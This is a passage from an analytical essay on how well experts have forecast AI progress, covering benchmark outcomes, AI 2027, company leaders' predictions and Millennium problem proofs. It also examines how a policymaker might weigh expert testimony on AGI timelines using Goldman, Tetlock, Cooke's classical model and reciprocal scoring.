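Mayland's reasoning shows how the choice of comparison affected the forecast. The problems were about a century old on average, and people had solved only one of them, which suggests a very low chance in any five years. But early in 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had said that his company might be a year and a half from solving one. Mayland took this seriously and gave a 40% chance by 2030, twice the panel's median. He was surprised that other panellists seemed to give the statement so little weight. The base rate reflected mathematicians working without AI, but the only evidence that this was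 about to change was the word of Hassabis, who had a product to promote.

Todd's forecast was further off than the panel's. He gave a 7% chance by the end of 2027, partly because he expected a larger gap between answering hard questions with known answers and finding something new.

The order of events was as surprising as the speed. AI Impacts' respondents put HLMI at 2042, twelve years before their date for AI solving a Millennium problem. They apparently expected machines to do every human task better and more cheaply than people before machines solved the hardest problems in mathematics. These forecasts are consistent, because people hadn't solved those problems either. But the researchers misjudged which tasks are hard for AI, which makes the proofs difficult to interpret. Either AI is much further along than they thought, or success in mathematics was never a good sign of overall progress.

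Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who used to doubt that AI would take over in his lifetime, rejects the second reading. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago he and other sceptics would have said the time to panic was when AI solved a Millennium problem. He thinks they should keep to that test rather than choose a new one each time AI passes the old one. His demand is fair, and he admits he was wrong, which few people in this debate do. But people can also name a poor test in advance. For example, the program that beat the world chess champion in 1997 could only play chess.

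Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* raises the same doubt about the Riemann proof. The intelligence the proof required may not extend far beyond abstract subjects such as mathematics and coding, so the same models might still struggle to plan a wedding. But a system good only at mathematics and code might still speed up AI research, because making AI models more efficient is partly a mathematical problem.

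### Test scores and time horizons

AI has beaten other forecasts by smaller margins. The figures below come from Todd, Murphy and colleagues and LEAP's spring 2026 survey.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard problems with known answers) | LEAP experts: 75% by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026, well above the panel's average | 53% by the end of 2025 |
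| Longest software task AI completes 80% of the time | LEAP experts: 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| Share of work done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The third measure is the time horizon, devised by the evaluation group METR. METR rates software tasks by how long a skilled person would need for them, then finds the longest tasks that a model completes at a given success rate. When the Forecasting Research Institute opened its survey on 20 April 2026, the record at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours by the end of the year, which implied a doubling about every seven months. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR put a new model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. The experts'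 median would therefore be too low if any model improved on that by more than about 10% in the rest of the year. Todd had forecast 6 hours, and in October he thought the year was on course for it.

The same experts' median forecast for reaching an eight-hour horizon was 2030. If the horizon had reached 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 and kept doubling every seven months, it would pass eight hours in autumn 2027. So the typical expert seems to have extended the trend for a few months and then expected it to slow. The superforecasters' date of 2028 was closer to the trend, and the public's was 2037.

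Todd gives two reasons why his own forecasts underestimated progress. First, progress had sped up in 2024, and early in 2025 nobody knew whether the faster pace would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. This was a sensible hedge, but the faster trend continued, so those forecasts tended to be too low. Second, he thought about gains in test scores as percentage points instead of ratios. A model that goes from 2% to 4% has doubled its score, and a similar step later may take it from 10% to 20%, while a forecaster who thinks in percentage points expects 12%.

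Forecasts made only a year ahead have done better. In a survey that was open when OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, people predicted scores for the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives most of these results.

| Test | Median forecast | Score at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
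| Cybench (hacking) | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 81% |

One of the four forecasts was almost exact, two were too low and one was too high. The almost exact forecast was accurate partly because some people answered after the announcement of o3. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* points out that o3's score of 24% had already passed the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who answered before the announcement. Those who knew about o3 gave much higher figures.

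Older records are mixed too. An analysis published by Open Philanthropy found that forecasters in an earlier Metaculus tournament with cash prizes had underestimated progress on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI. But Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed the 32 milestones in AI Impacts' 2016 survey and judged that the researchers had been "just right" overall. By then, AI had learned to write school essays sooner than many people expected, but it still couldn't fold laundry or beat people at the video game Angry Birds. So AI researchers haven't always underestimated progress in their field, and the clearest run of underestimates begins with the language models of 2022.

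### Forecasts that came too early

Some forecasts have predicted faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, described month by month how AI might become superintelligent by the end of 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write the scenario, compared its numerical predictions with events and found that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. With more data, they raised the estimate to about 75% in July 2026.

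Individual predictions varied widely around this average. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it rose to only 74.5%. OpenAI reached a valuation of $500 billion about four months after the scenario's leading company did, but its revenue of about $20 billion a year was slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion. Progress on time horizons was slightly faster than the central path of the scenario's model, but only 66% as fast as the published curve, which contained an error. Most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule, including the prediction that coding agents would start to change programmers' work while personal assistants struggled to find users.

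At 65% of the scenario's pace, events it placed at the end of 2027 would happen in mid-2029, and at 75%, around the end of 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo expect somewhat later dates because they think growth in computing power and research staff will slow. The scenario described the path they thought most likely, which came earlier than their median forecasts, so a pace below 100% is unsurprising. Although they had an obvious interest in grading their own scenario well, they gave it a mediocre grade.

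Leaders of AI companies have a worse reputation, and some of it is deserved. In December 2024 Elon Musk called it increasingly likely that AI would surpass the intelligence of any single human by the end of 2025. The date passed without a system that could reliably replace a typical office worker. One LEAP panellist described a forecast by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that AI would do 90% of US coding within six months, as a "fantastic dud". Their boldest claims are still open, however. Murphy and colleagues quote these among others:

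- Amodei, in January 2025, expected systems better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027.
- Altman, in the same month, thought AGI would probably arrive during President Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029.
- Hassabis, in August 2025, expected AGI in perhaps five to ten years.

Hassabis's remark about a Millennium problem was one of the best forecasts. His estimate was a year and a half from the start of 2025, or mid-2026, and the Navier-Stokes proof came about two months after that, though from a rival company. Todd concludes that the leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. Things they expected in six months usually took six to eighteen, so allowing up to three times as long would have worked well.

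Applying Todd's rule to Amodei's forecast gives a date between the end of 2026 and the end of 2033. But Todd derived the rule from short-term forecasts about the next versions of existing products, and there is no evidence that it works for AGI.

The best-known forecast that proved too optimistic came from Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. Ten years later, hospitals still train and employ them. Reading images is only part of a radiologist's job, and hospitals also have to buy the software, trust it and decide who is responsible for its mistakes. During the same years, Hinton thought general AI was decades away. He later shortened that estimate sharply, so by his own later judgment he had been too cautious about the technology as a whole.

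### Money, jobs and growth

Most forecasters expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment by now, and so far they have been right. Todd also predicted that most of the economy would carry on as normal for a while. This supports people such as Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect capabilities to advance faster than their effects. But the forecast was easy, because national employment and output seldom change much in two years, and predicting no change would have done equally well.

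The harder forecasts can't be checked yet. The median LEAP expert expects the number of white-collar jobs in the United States to grow by 2% between January 2025 and December 2030, compared with 6.8% if the recent trend continued. Amodei said in May 2025 that AI could raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. If the experts are right, white-collar jobs will grow unusually slowly, but unemployment will not rise to anything like the level Amodei described.

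Revenue is a measure of AI progress between test scores and effects on the wider economy, because it depends on customers finding a product useful enough to pay for. Forecasters underestimated its growth. Even *AI 2027* forecast that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Todd may have overcorrected. His median forecast for all the leading companies by the end of 2026 was $225 billion, and he thinks this is the one forecast where he might prove too optimistic.

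Three of the formal forecasts Todd could score by October fell within his stated ranges, and two were much too low. Todd is scoring his own predictions, as Brooks does, and for some of the earlier ones he also had to decide what counted as being on track. His conclusion that AI has been underestimated supports his March 2025 article, which argued for a significant chance of AGI by 2030. But most of the outcomes in his comparison are public numbers, and on several of them he includes himself among those who underestimated progress.

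### From mathematics to AGI

The size of one conspicuous error can't reliably correct a forecast of something else, and two attempts to correct AGI dates this way differ by half a century. AI Impacts' respondents expected a Millennium problem to take 30 years, and it took 21 months, about 6% as long. In the same survey, they put HLMI 18 years away. Taking 6% of that gives about one year, so HLMI should have arrived around the start of 2026, and it didn't. Tripling the 18 years, because Simon's forecast is still unfulfilled after three times the period he gave, puts HLMI in 2078.

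The forecasters may have been wrong because they underestimated how fast AI improves in general. Another possibility is that mathematics and programming suit AI unusually well, because a computer can check the answers and developers can therefore train a model on enormous numbers of attempts with immediate feedback. Much of what people do at work can't be checked this way. For example, a computer can't mark a negotiation or a hiring decision, and the result may not be clear for years.

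AGI needs nearly all of these abilities, so its date depends on which one arrives last. Suppose AGI requires five abilities, and forecasters expected mathematics in 2054 and the other four by 2045. If mathematics arrives in 2026 instead, the expected date of AGI moves from 2054 to 2045. If they had expected mathematics in 2040, its early arrival would not have changed the date. AGI would come much sooner only if whatever sped up mathematics also sped up the other abilities.

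How much the forecasting errors add up to depends on whether they share a cause. If one general cause explains them all, they amount to little more than a single surprise, but that cause probably applies to AGI too. Errors with separate causes count as more surprises, though each is less relevant to AGI. So critics of late dates can't treat a long list of beaten benchmarks as many independent forecasting failures and also assume that all of them are relevant to AGI.

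The evidence for a general cause is mixed. AI improved faster than forecasters expected at hacking and using a computer, but computers can mark those tests too, and it improved more slowly than they expected at repairing software. Revenue is better evidence, because customers were paying for help with real work, although some of that work was programming. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, was earning over $500 million a year by September 2025. The lack of any visible effect on employment is slight evidence against a general cause. The choice of tests may also make progress look faster than it is, because researchers tend to write tests that AI can partly pass. A test on which every model scores zero is of little use for comparing them.

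Forecasters have changed their predictions only slightly. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 264 experts and superforecasters to repeat their forecasts of AI's impact by 2040. They answered before AI solved the Millennium problems. On a scale where electricity is at level 8 and agriculture at level 9, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Across the whole panel, 15% raised their answer by more than one level and 11% lowered it by more than one level.

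The minister can use the record without knowing the cause. Suppose that B's 10% is right if forecasters have underestimated AI in general, and C's 1% is right if they have misjudged only mathematics and similar work. Then the full programme is worth its cost if the chance of a general error is above 22%. The same threshold applied to the chance that the old failures are a poor comparison. Revenue and the wide range of tests make it hard to be 78% sure that the error is confined to a few subjects. C could reply that even a general error might not justify B's 10%, since AGI could still be fifteen years away even if AI as a whole is progressing faster than forecasters expected.

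Forecasts of how well AI systems will do work that computers cannot mark would help to settle this, especially if people made them before seeing the systems' results. The next group of questions from the 2022 tournament, including the one about Bostrom and AGI, resolves in 2030, by which time the minister's four years will be over.

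## How much weight expert testimony deserves when the event cannot be tested

The minister has to decide before 2030 how far to trust researchers B and C, and has no time to become an AI researcher. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a novice in this position could reasonably believe one expert rather than another. He considered five kinds of evidence:

- the arguments that each expert gives;
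- how many other experts agree with each of them;
- what other experts think of their ability, including their formal qualifications;
- their interests and biases;
- their track records.

Goldman thought track records might be the most useful of the five kinds of evidence. Nobody has a track record of predicting AGI, so the minister has to work out how far to rely on the other four, and whether a record on different questions could serve as a substitute.

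### Goldman's tests applied to AI researchers

Experts' arguments are of limited help to a novice, because only another expert can check many of their premises. The minister, for example, can't tell whether language models lack some ability that more training would never supply. Goldman suggests watching how the debate goes. If B can answer each of C's objections and C never has an answer to B's, that is some evidence that B knows more. Quick, smooth replies are weaker evidence, since a well-coached witness can give them too.

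*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a reply to Goldman, accepts that novices have little hope of settling an expert dispute for themselves, because experts' training gives them such an advantage. That advantage is smaller here because AI researchers have no training in predicting when AGI will arrive, and the minister can check part of the argument with ordinary arithmetic, for instance by asking why C's chance is so low until 2030 and rises so steeply afterwards.

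A major prize or a long list of citations shows that other researchers value someone's work, but not that the person is good at estimating uncertain quantities. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, cite a review of six expert panels in which the members' rankings of one another matched experience and publications but not accuracy.

Goldman illustrates the effect of interests with a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs. Of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Evidence about interests is most useful when only one side has something to gain. Company leaders, academics and safety organisations all have incentives to favour particular AGI dates, so such evidence gives the minister little reason to prefer B or C.

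A bias that a whole field shares is harder for an outsider to detect. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) suggested that optimists are more likely to become AI experts, and guessed that this could make an especially optimistic group's median date for human-level AI about two decades too early. But that guess predates large language models, and since 2022 forecasters have underestimated AI more often than they have overestimated it, so simply adding twenty years to experts' dates would not be a reliable correction.

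Goldman's example of a track record is an astronomer who predicts an eclipse over Santa Fe. Most people can't check the prediction when the astronomer makes it, but anyone in the city can check it on the day by looking up. If several such predictions come true, a novice who doesn't understand the astronomer's method can still infer that it works. AI researchers have records of this kind only for smaller claims, such as whether a new training method will improve a model.

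Goldman also distinguishes two senses of "expert". An expert in the weak sense knows the evidence on a question and what the leading people in the field make of it. An expert in the strong sense also has mostly true beliefs about the answer. Many AI researchers are experts on AGI's arrival in the weak sense, but nobody can yet tell which of them are experts in the strong sense. Physicists were in a similar position after they predicted the existence of a particle called the Higgs boson in 1964. They were right, but they could not have used the theory to predict that the particle would be discovered in 2012.

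AI researchers can explain what current systems fail at, what their colleagues are trying and how similar problems were solved in the past. Using that knowledge to estimate the probability of human-level AI by 2030 is a separate skill, which the same person may not have. It therefore makes sense to ask researchers about the technical problems rather than for the forecast reporters usually request.

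### Tetlock's experts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran the best-known test of whether knowing a subject brings that second skill. He followed 284 experts from politics, universities, business and journalism for about twenty years. According to WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game*, he had analysed more than 82,000 of their predictions by 2003, some within their own fields and some outside them. Collins writes in *Expert Political judgment* that each question had three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election, and that the experts rated the likelihood of each from 0 to 10.

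Specialists struggled to predict better than experts from other fields or a simple rule that projected past frequencies forward. How people thought mattered more. *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, explains that "foxes", who are flexible and tentative, did significantly better than "hedgehogs", who rely on one big theory. Both sides of the AGI debate have hedgehogs, such as people who are sure that more computing power will be enough and people who are sure that language models are a dead end.

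Tetlock rejects the common summary of his study, that experts predict no better than chimpanzees throwing darts, and Collins points out in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment* that non-experts did worse than the experts. The main study covered only the next few years, so it couldn't show whether anyone can forecast decades ahead.

In a small side project that looked further ahead, Tetlock asked specialists and generalists in 1988 and 1997 how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked about changes to national borders. The last forecast period ended in 2022. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored the forecasts by the average squared difference between the stated probability and what happened, so lower scores are better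 and 0 is perfect.

| Average error | Specialists | Others |
|---|---|---|
| New nuclear powers | 0.034 | 0.057 |
| Border changes | 0.097 | 0.092 |

Specialists in nuclear weapons were clearly better than the others, while specialists in border disputes had no advantage. The researchers had suspected that nuclear specialists would exaggerate the danger, because doing so would make their subject seem important. These specialists did overestimate the danger, but by less than the generalists did.

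This is evidence that expertise can improve forecasts up to 25 years ahead, though only four nuclear specialists took part in 1988 and eleven in 1997. Tetlock and colleagues also chose rare, slow-developing events to give the forecasters a fair chance. A nuclear specialist could see which countries had weapons programmes and knew how earlier programmes had gone. AI researchers may have a similar advantage if AGI needs only more of what the leading companies are already doing, but if it needs an unknown discovery, they may be no better able to predict it than the specialists in borders were to predict border changes.

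### Scoring experts before trusting them

Roger Cooke, a specialist in risk analysis, has a more direct way to find out who is good at judging uncertain quantities. In his "classical model", experts answer the questions that matter along with test questions from their field. The organisers know the answers to the test questions, or soon will, but the experts don't.

For each question an expert gives three numbers: one that the true value has a 5% chance of falling below, one with a 50% chance and one with a 95% chance. These divide the possible values into four ranges, and over many questions the true values should fall into those ranges 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. The organisers then score two things:

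- Calibration, the probability that an expert whose percentages were correct would match the true values this badly or worse through bad luck.
- Informativeness, which is higher when the expert's ranges are narrower.

The expert's weight is the product of the two scores. *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) gives the formula for calibration, which begins with 2*M* Σ *s* ln(*s*/*p*), where *M* is the number of test questions, *s* is the share of true values that fell in each range, and *p* is the share that should have. The organisers look up the result in a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom to get the probability.

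Suppose B and C each answer ten test questions about AI, and C gives much narrower ranges. The informativeness scores and counts below are invented.

| | Expected | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True value below the 5% number | 0.5 | 1 | 3 |
| Between the 5% and 50% numbers | 4.5 | 4 | 2 |
| Between the 50% and 95% numbers | 4.5 | 4 | 2 |
| Above the 95% number | 0.5 | 1 | 3 |
| Result of the formula | | 0.89 | 15.0 |
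| Calibration | | 0.83 | 0.0018 |
| Informativeness | | 1 | 3 |
| Calibration × informativeness | | 0.83 | 0.0054 |
| Share of the weight | | 99.4% | 0.6% |

C was three times as informative but was wrong far too often. Calibration scores vary so much more than informativeness scores that narrow ranges can't make up for this. Combining B's 10% and C's 1% with these weights gives a 9.9% chance of AGI by the end of 2030, and the minister should pay for the full programme. If B and C had swapped results, the combined chance would be 1.1% and the minister should not. (The full method can also set a minimum for calibration, which would leave C with no weight at all.)

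The weights on real panels can be almost as uneven. Colson and Cooke describe a study of the damage invasive species do in the Great Lakes, in which nine experts answered 13 test questions and two of them received all the weight, 65% and 35%. Across 49 studies, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, found that only 133 of 516 experts, all specialists in their panel's subject, reached a calibration score of 0.05, a common cut-off in statistics.

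To check whether the differences between experts were just luck, Cooke and colleagues shuffled the answers among the experts on each panel a thousand times. If they were, a panel's average calibration should have beaten 95% of its shuffled versions in two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20. They also calculated the experts' weights from most of the test questions and tried them on the rest. The weighted combination got a better overall score than a simple average in 42 of the 49 studies.

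On the questions held back, the weighted combinations succeeded by being more informative, but the simple averages were slightly better calibrated, at 0.54 against 0.43. That matters to the minister, because a range that is too narrow could be worse than one that is too wide for someone worried about a small chance of early AGI. Cooke is also assessing a method he invented, and these checks still use test questions. Colson and Cooke acknowledge that the true answers to the questions that prompted the study were later collected for only two of 45 earlier studies.

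### Questions that could stand in for AGI

Hanea and Nane rank test questions by how closely they resemble the real question and by whether anyone knows the answer yet. The examples below apply their ranking to AGI.

| | Answer not yet known | Answer known only to the organisers |
|---|---|---|
| Same subject | Best: how long a software task will AI be able to complete next June? | Reasonable: how did an unreleased model score on a private test? |
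| Neighbouring subject | Reasonable: how much will the largest companies spend on data centres next year? | Last resort: how long did a little-known invention take to reach wide use? |

Even the best of these is quite different from AGI. Hanea and Nane also want test questions to have exactly the same form as the real question, because they see no reason to assume that skill at one task carries over to another. They cite two studies in which experts who were better at judging single quantities tended to be worse at judging how quantities depend on one another.

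To match the real question, the organisers should ask forecasters for the year in which AI will first do various things. But they can score an answer soon only if the thing happens soon, and scoring only those answers would favour people who habitually give early dates. The organisers would have to set a deadline for every question and also count the things that had not happened by then.

There is little direct evidence on whether short-term forecasting skill carries over to long-term questions. In the 2022 tournament, participants' early accuracy was not linked to their views of long-term risk, but this doesn't show that short-term skill is useless, since nobody knows which of those views is right. The Forecasting Research Institute also reports that the most and least accurate groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, too little to identify a clearly better group. Older forecasts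 don't help much either. Open Philanthropy has noted that many are too vague to score or depend on information that is now hard to find.

In Tetlock's side project, specialists had an early advantage in forecasting nuclear weapons but not borders, and accuracy declined about 2.5 times as fast on borders. With only two subjects, this could be a coincidence, but it suggests that experts' longer forecasts may deserve more trust on subjects where they can show some skill over five years.

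The minister could reasonably use test questions to screen out badly calibrated experts, without relying on exact weights. Hanea and Nane give an example of how little the finer differences in score can mean. Two experts gave identical ranges for ten questions, but one also got the middle number exactly right four times. Because of how the method counts such hits, that expert scored lower on calibration, at 0.39 compared with 0.83.

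### What "not within 20 years" is worth

Suppose the minister gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years, then hears an expert say that it won't. How much the minister should change that estimate depends on how often experts say this when it is true and when it is false. The rates in the table are invented.

| How often experts say "not within 20 years" | Chance of AGI within 20 years if the expert says it | If the expert doesn't say it |
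|---|---|---|
| 90% of the time, whether or not it is true | 50% | 50% |
| 90% if it is true, 60% if it is false | 40% | 80% |
| 90% if it is true, never if it is false | 0% | 91% |

In the top row, the expert makes the statement out of habit, so the minister learns nothing from it, however eminent the expert. The middle row's 40% is 0.5 × 0.6 divided by (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9). In the bottom row, the statement settles the question. Most real experts probably fall somewhere between the top and bottom rows, but nobody knows where, because nobody has fairly counted past denials.

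The middle row also shows why a change of mind can be more informative than a repeated opinion. Experts there say "not within 20 years" so often that hearing it again lowers the chance by only ten points, while hearing one of them stop saying it raises the chance by thirty. By the same reasoning, Geoffrey Hinton gave us more information by abandoning his old estimate in 2023 than he would have by repeating it. Likewise, a company leader who has always predicted AGI within five years would be most informative after changing that prediction to twenty.

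A second expert's agreement may add nothing. If a second expert in the middle row reaches the same conclusion independently, the chance falls from 40% to 31%, but if that expert merely repeats the first one's view, it stays at 40%. Goldman proves that the second expert doesn't have to be a perfect copy for this to happen. Suppose the second agrees with the first 80% of the time, whether the first is right or wrong. That agreement is worthless as evidence. It counts only if the second expert is more likely to agree when the first is right than when the first is wrong.

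### 1,580 answers are not 1,580 witnesses

AI researchers mostly don't copy one another's forecasts, but they read the same papers, use the same models and remember the same disappointments. If these influences lead one researcher to predict a date that is too late, they will probably have the same effect on others. Goldman thinks such shared influences are extremely common among people in the same field.

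Suppose that *n* people make equally good forecasts and that the average correlation between their errors is *r*. By a standard formula, their average is only as accurate as the average of *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent forecasts. The latest AI Impacts survey had 1,580 respondents, although fewer answered each question.

| Assumed correlation | Number of independent forecasts that 1,580 are worth |
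|---|---|
| 0 | 1,580 |
| 0.01 | 94 |
| 0.1 | 9.9 |
| 0.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 |

The correlation for AGI dates is unknown, so the 0.3 is an assumption. Measuring it would take many resolved forecasts from the same people. But even a small correlation removes most of the benefit of a large survey. At 0.3, the first ten respondents are equivalent to 2.7 independent forecasts, and the other 1,570 add only 0.6.

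Respondents' errors may be related even though their answers vary widely. If a mistaken assumption they all shared added fifteen years to every estimate, the estimates would be just as spread out. Experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI in the 2022 tournament, which looks like a shared error.

A survey of 1,580 people is still a good way to find out what AI researchers think, but surveying so many can't make their combined forecast much more accurate. The minister would do better to consult people whose mistakes have different causes. Suppose forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.3 within each of two large groups, such as AI researchers and economists, but only 0.1 between the groups. An average that weights the groups equally would then be as accurate as the average of five independent forecasts. With AI researchers alone, the equivalent number would never exceed 3.4, even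 if a million more were added.

### Milestones and conditional forecasts

Slow feedback makes extreme risks hard to forecast. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), which Tetlock co-wrote, adds that it is hard to find short-term events that reveal much about the long-term outcome. Forecasts of AGI face the same difficulty.

When a forecast of AGI can't be tested, the usual substitute is to test forecasts of a milestone that should come before it. A milestone, however impressive, helps the minister choose between B and C only if they give it different probabilities. Suppose B gives a 60% chance that AI will complete weeks-long software projects on its own by the end of 2027, and C gives 20%. A minister who started out evenly split should give B a 75% chance of being the better forecaster if AI reaches the milestone by then, and 33% if it doesn't.

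People can still disagree about what a milestone implies for AGI, as they do about the proofs in mathematics. Good milestones also soon stop being useful. Sarma and colleagues report that leading tests of AI often become too easy within two years of release, and that test questions often leak into the data used to train the models. They want independent organisations to keep writing new tests and to keep some questions private.

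Conditional forecasts deal with part of this problem, because experts have to say in advance how a milestone would change their estimates. C might put the chance of AGI by the end of 2030 at 4% if AI completes those projects by the end of 2027, and at 0.25% if it doesn't. These answers fit C's other forecasts, since 20% of 4% plus 80% of 0.25% is 1%. The minister can also see from them that the milestone would raise even C's estimate above the 3% at which the full programme is worth its cost. B and C would then agree on what to do, while still disagreeing about the date.

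Conditional forecasts can mislead when they are used to judge policies. Sarma and colleagues think governments ignore forecasts partly because a bare probability doesn't show what difference a decision would make, and they recommend asking how timelines would change under different policies. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) explain the problem in *Reciprocal Scoring*. A forecaster who firmly believes that masks save lives might still predict more COVID-19 deaths in a year when the government makes masks compulsory than in a year when it doesn't, because governments are more likely to require masks when many people are dying.

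Forecasters may likewise expect AGI sooner if the minister funds the full programme, because a minister is more likely to fund it after alarming news. Karger and colleagues would ask people to imagine that the government adopts the policy immediately and that everything else stays the same. This removes the confusion, but nobody can score the answers, because we can't observe both what happens with the policy and what happens without it.

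### Predicting other forecasters

Reciprocal scoring is meant to reward careful answers to questions whose outcomes can't be checked. The organisers divide forecasters with good records into two groups that don't communicate. Each person predicts the other group's median forecast, and those who come closest win the most money. If everyone expects the other group to work hard and answer honestly, the best strategy is to look for the true answer, because the other group's median will probably be close to it.

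Karger and colleagues tested this in two studies. In the first, they asked questions whose answers would become known, and randomly assigned people to different scoring rules. People scored on how well they predicted other forecasters' answers were as accurate as people scored against the real outcomes, and both groups were more accurate than people who expected no score. In the second, groups of skilled forecasters estimated how 13 US government policies would affect deaths from COVID-19. The groups ranked the policies similarly, and Karger and colleagues think the rankings still look sensible in hindsight.

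The method can fail if people settle on an easy answer. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters estimating how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They all win if they agree, so they could all write zero without doing any work. One forecaster known to be conscientious would break this arrangement, because the others would have to predict that person's answer.

Private information is a more serious problem for AGI. An employee who has seen a powerful unreleased model would lose money by using that knowledge in a forecast, unless the other group was likely to have it too. Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams that share what they know. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding a piece of information, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5%. Large teams can therefore help with an obscure article that anyone could find, but not with a secret that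 a company keeps from outsiders.

Reciprocal scoring also can't correct an error that both groups share, and it rewards people for predicting that error accurately. If every forecaster in 2022 had known that the others distrusted recent progress in AI, the winning answer would have been too low. The first study is good evidence that the method makes people try as hard as ordinary scoring does, but it doesn't show that trying hard is enough to accurately forecast events decades away.

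### Making opponents find their disagreement

Arguing with opponents in the 2022 tournament mostly didn't lead people to agree. But agreement may be the wrong goal, since people can also agree because they are tired of arguing or are deferring to the most confident person in the group.

Sarma and colleagues would rather know exactly what the experts disagree about. They may disagree about facts, such as how quickly AI is speeding up research, about theory, such as whether current methods have a fundamental limit, or about values, such as how much harm from a false alarm is acceptable. More evidence could settle a dispute about facts, but no forecast can settle one about values, and the minister should not count a dispute about values as uncertainty about when human-level AI will arrive.

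Tetlock and colleagues propose that opposing schools of thought draw up a list of bets together. Each side states in advance how likely it thinks various events are and how far each result would change its mind. A public scorecard then records whether people changed their minds as much as they said they would. The method has no track record yet on a question like AGI. Its most likely weakness is that the losing side will dispute the result, as people do when AI passes a test they once took seriously. B and C should therefore also agree beforehand on who will decide whether the event has happened.
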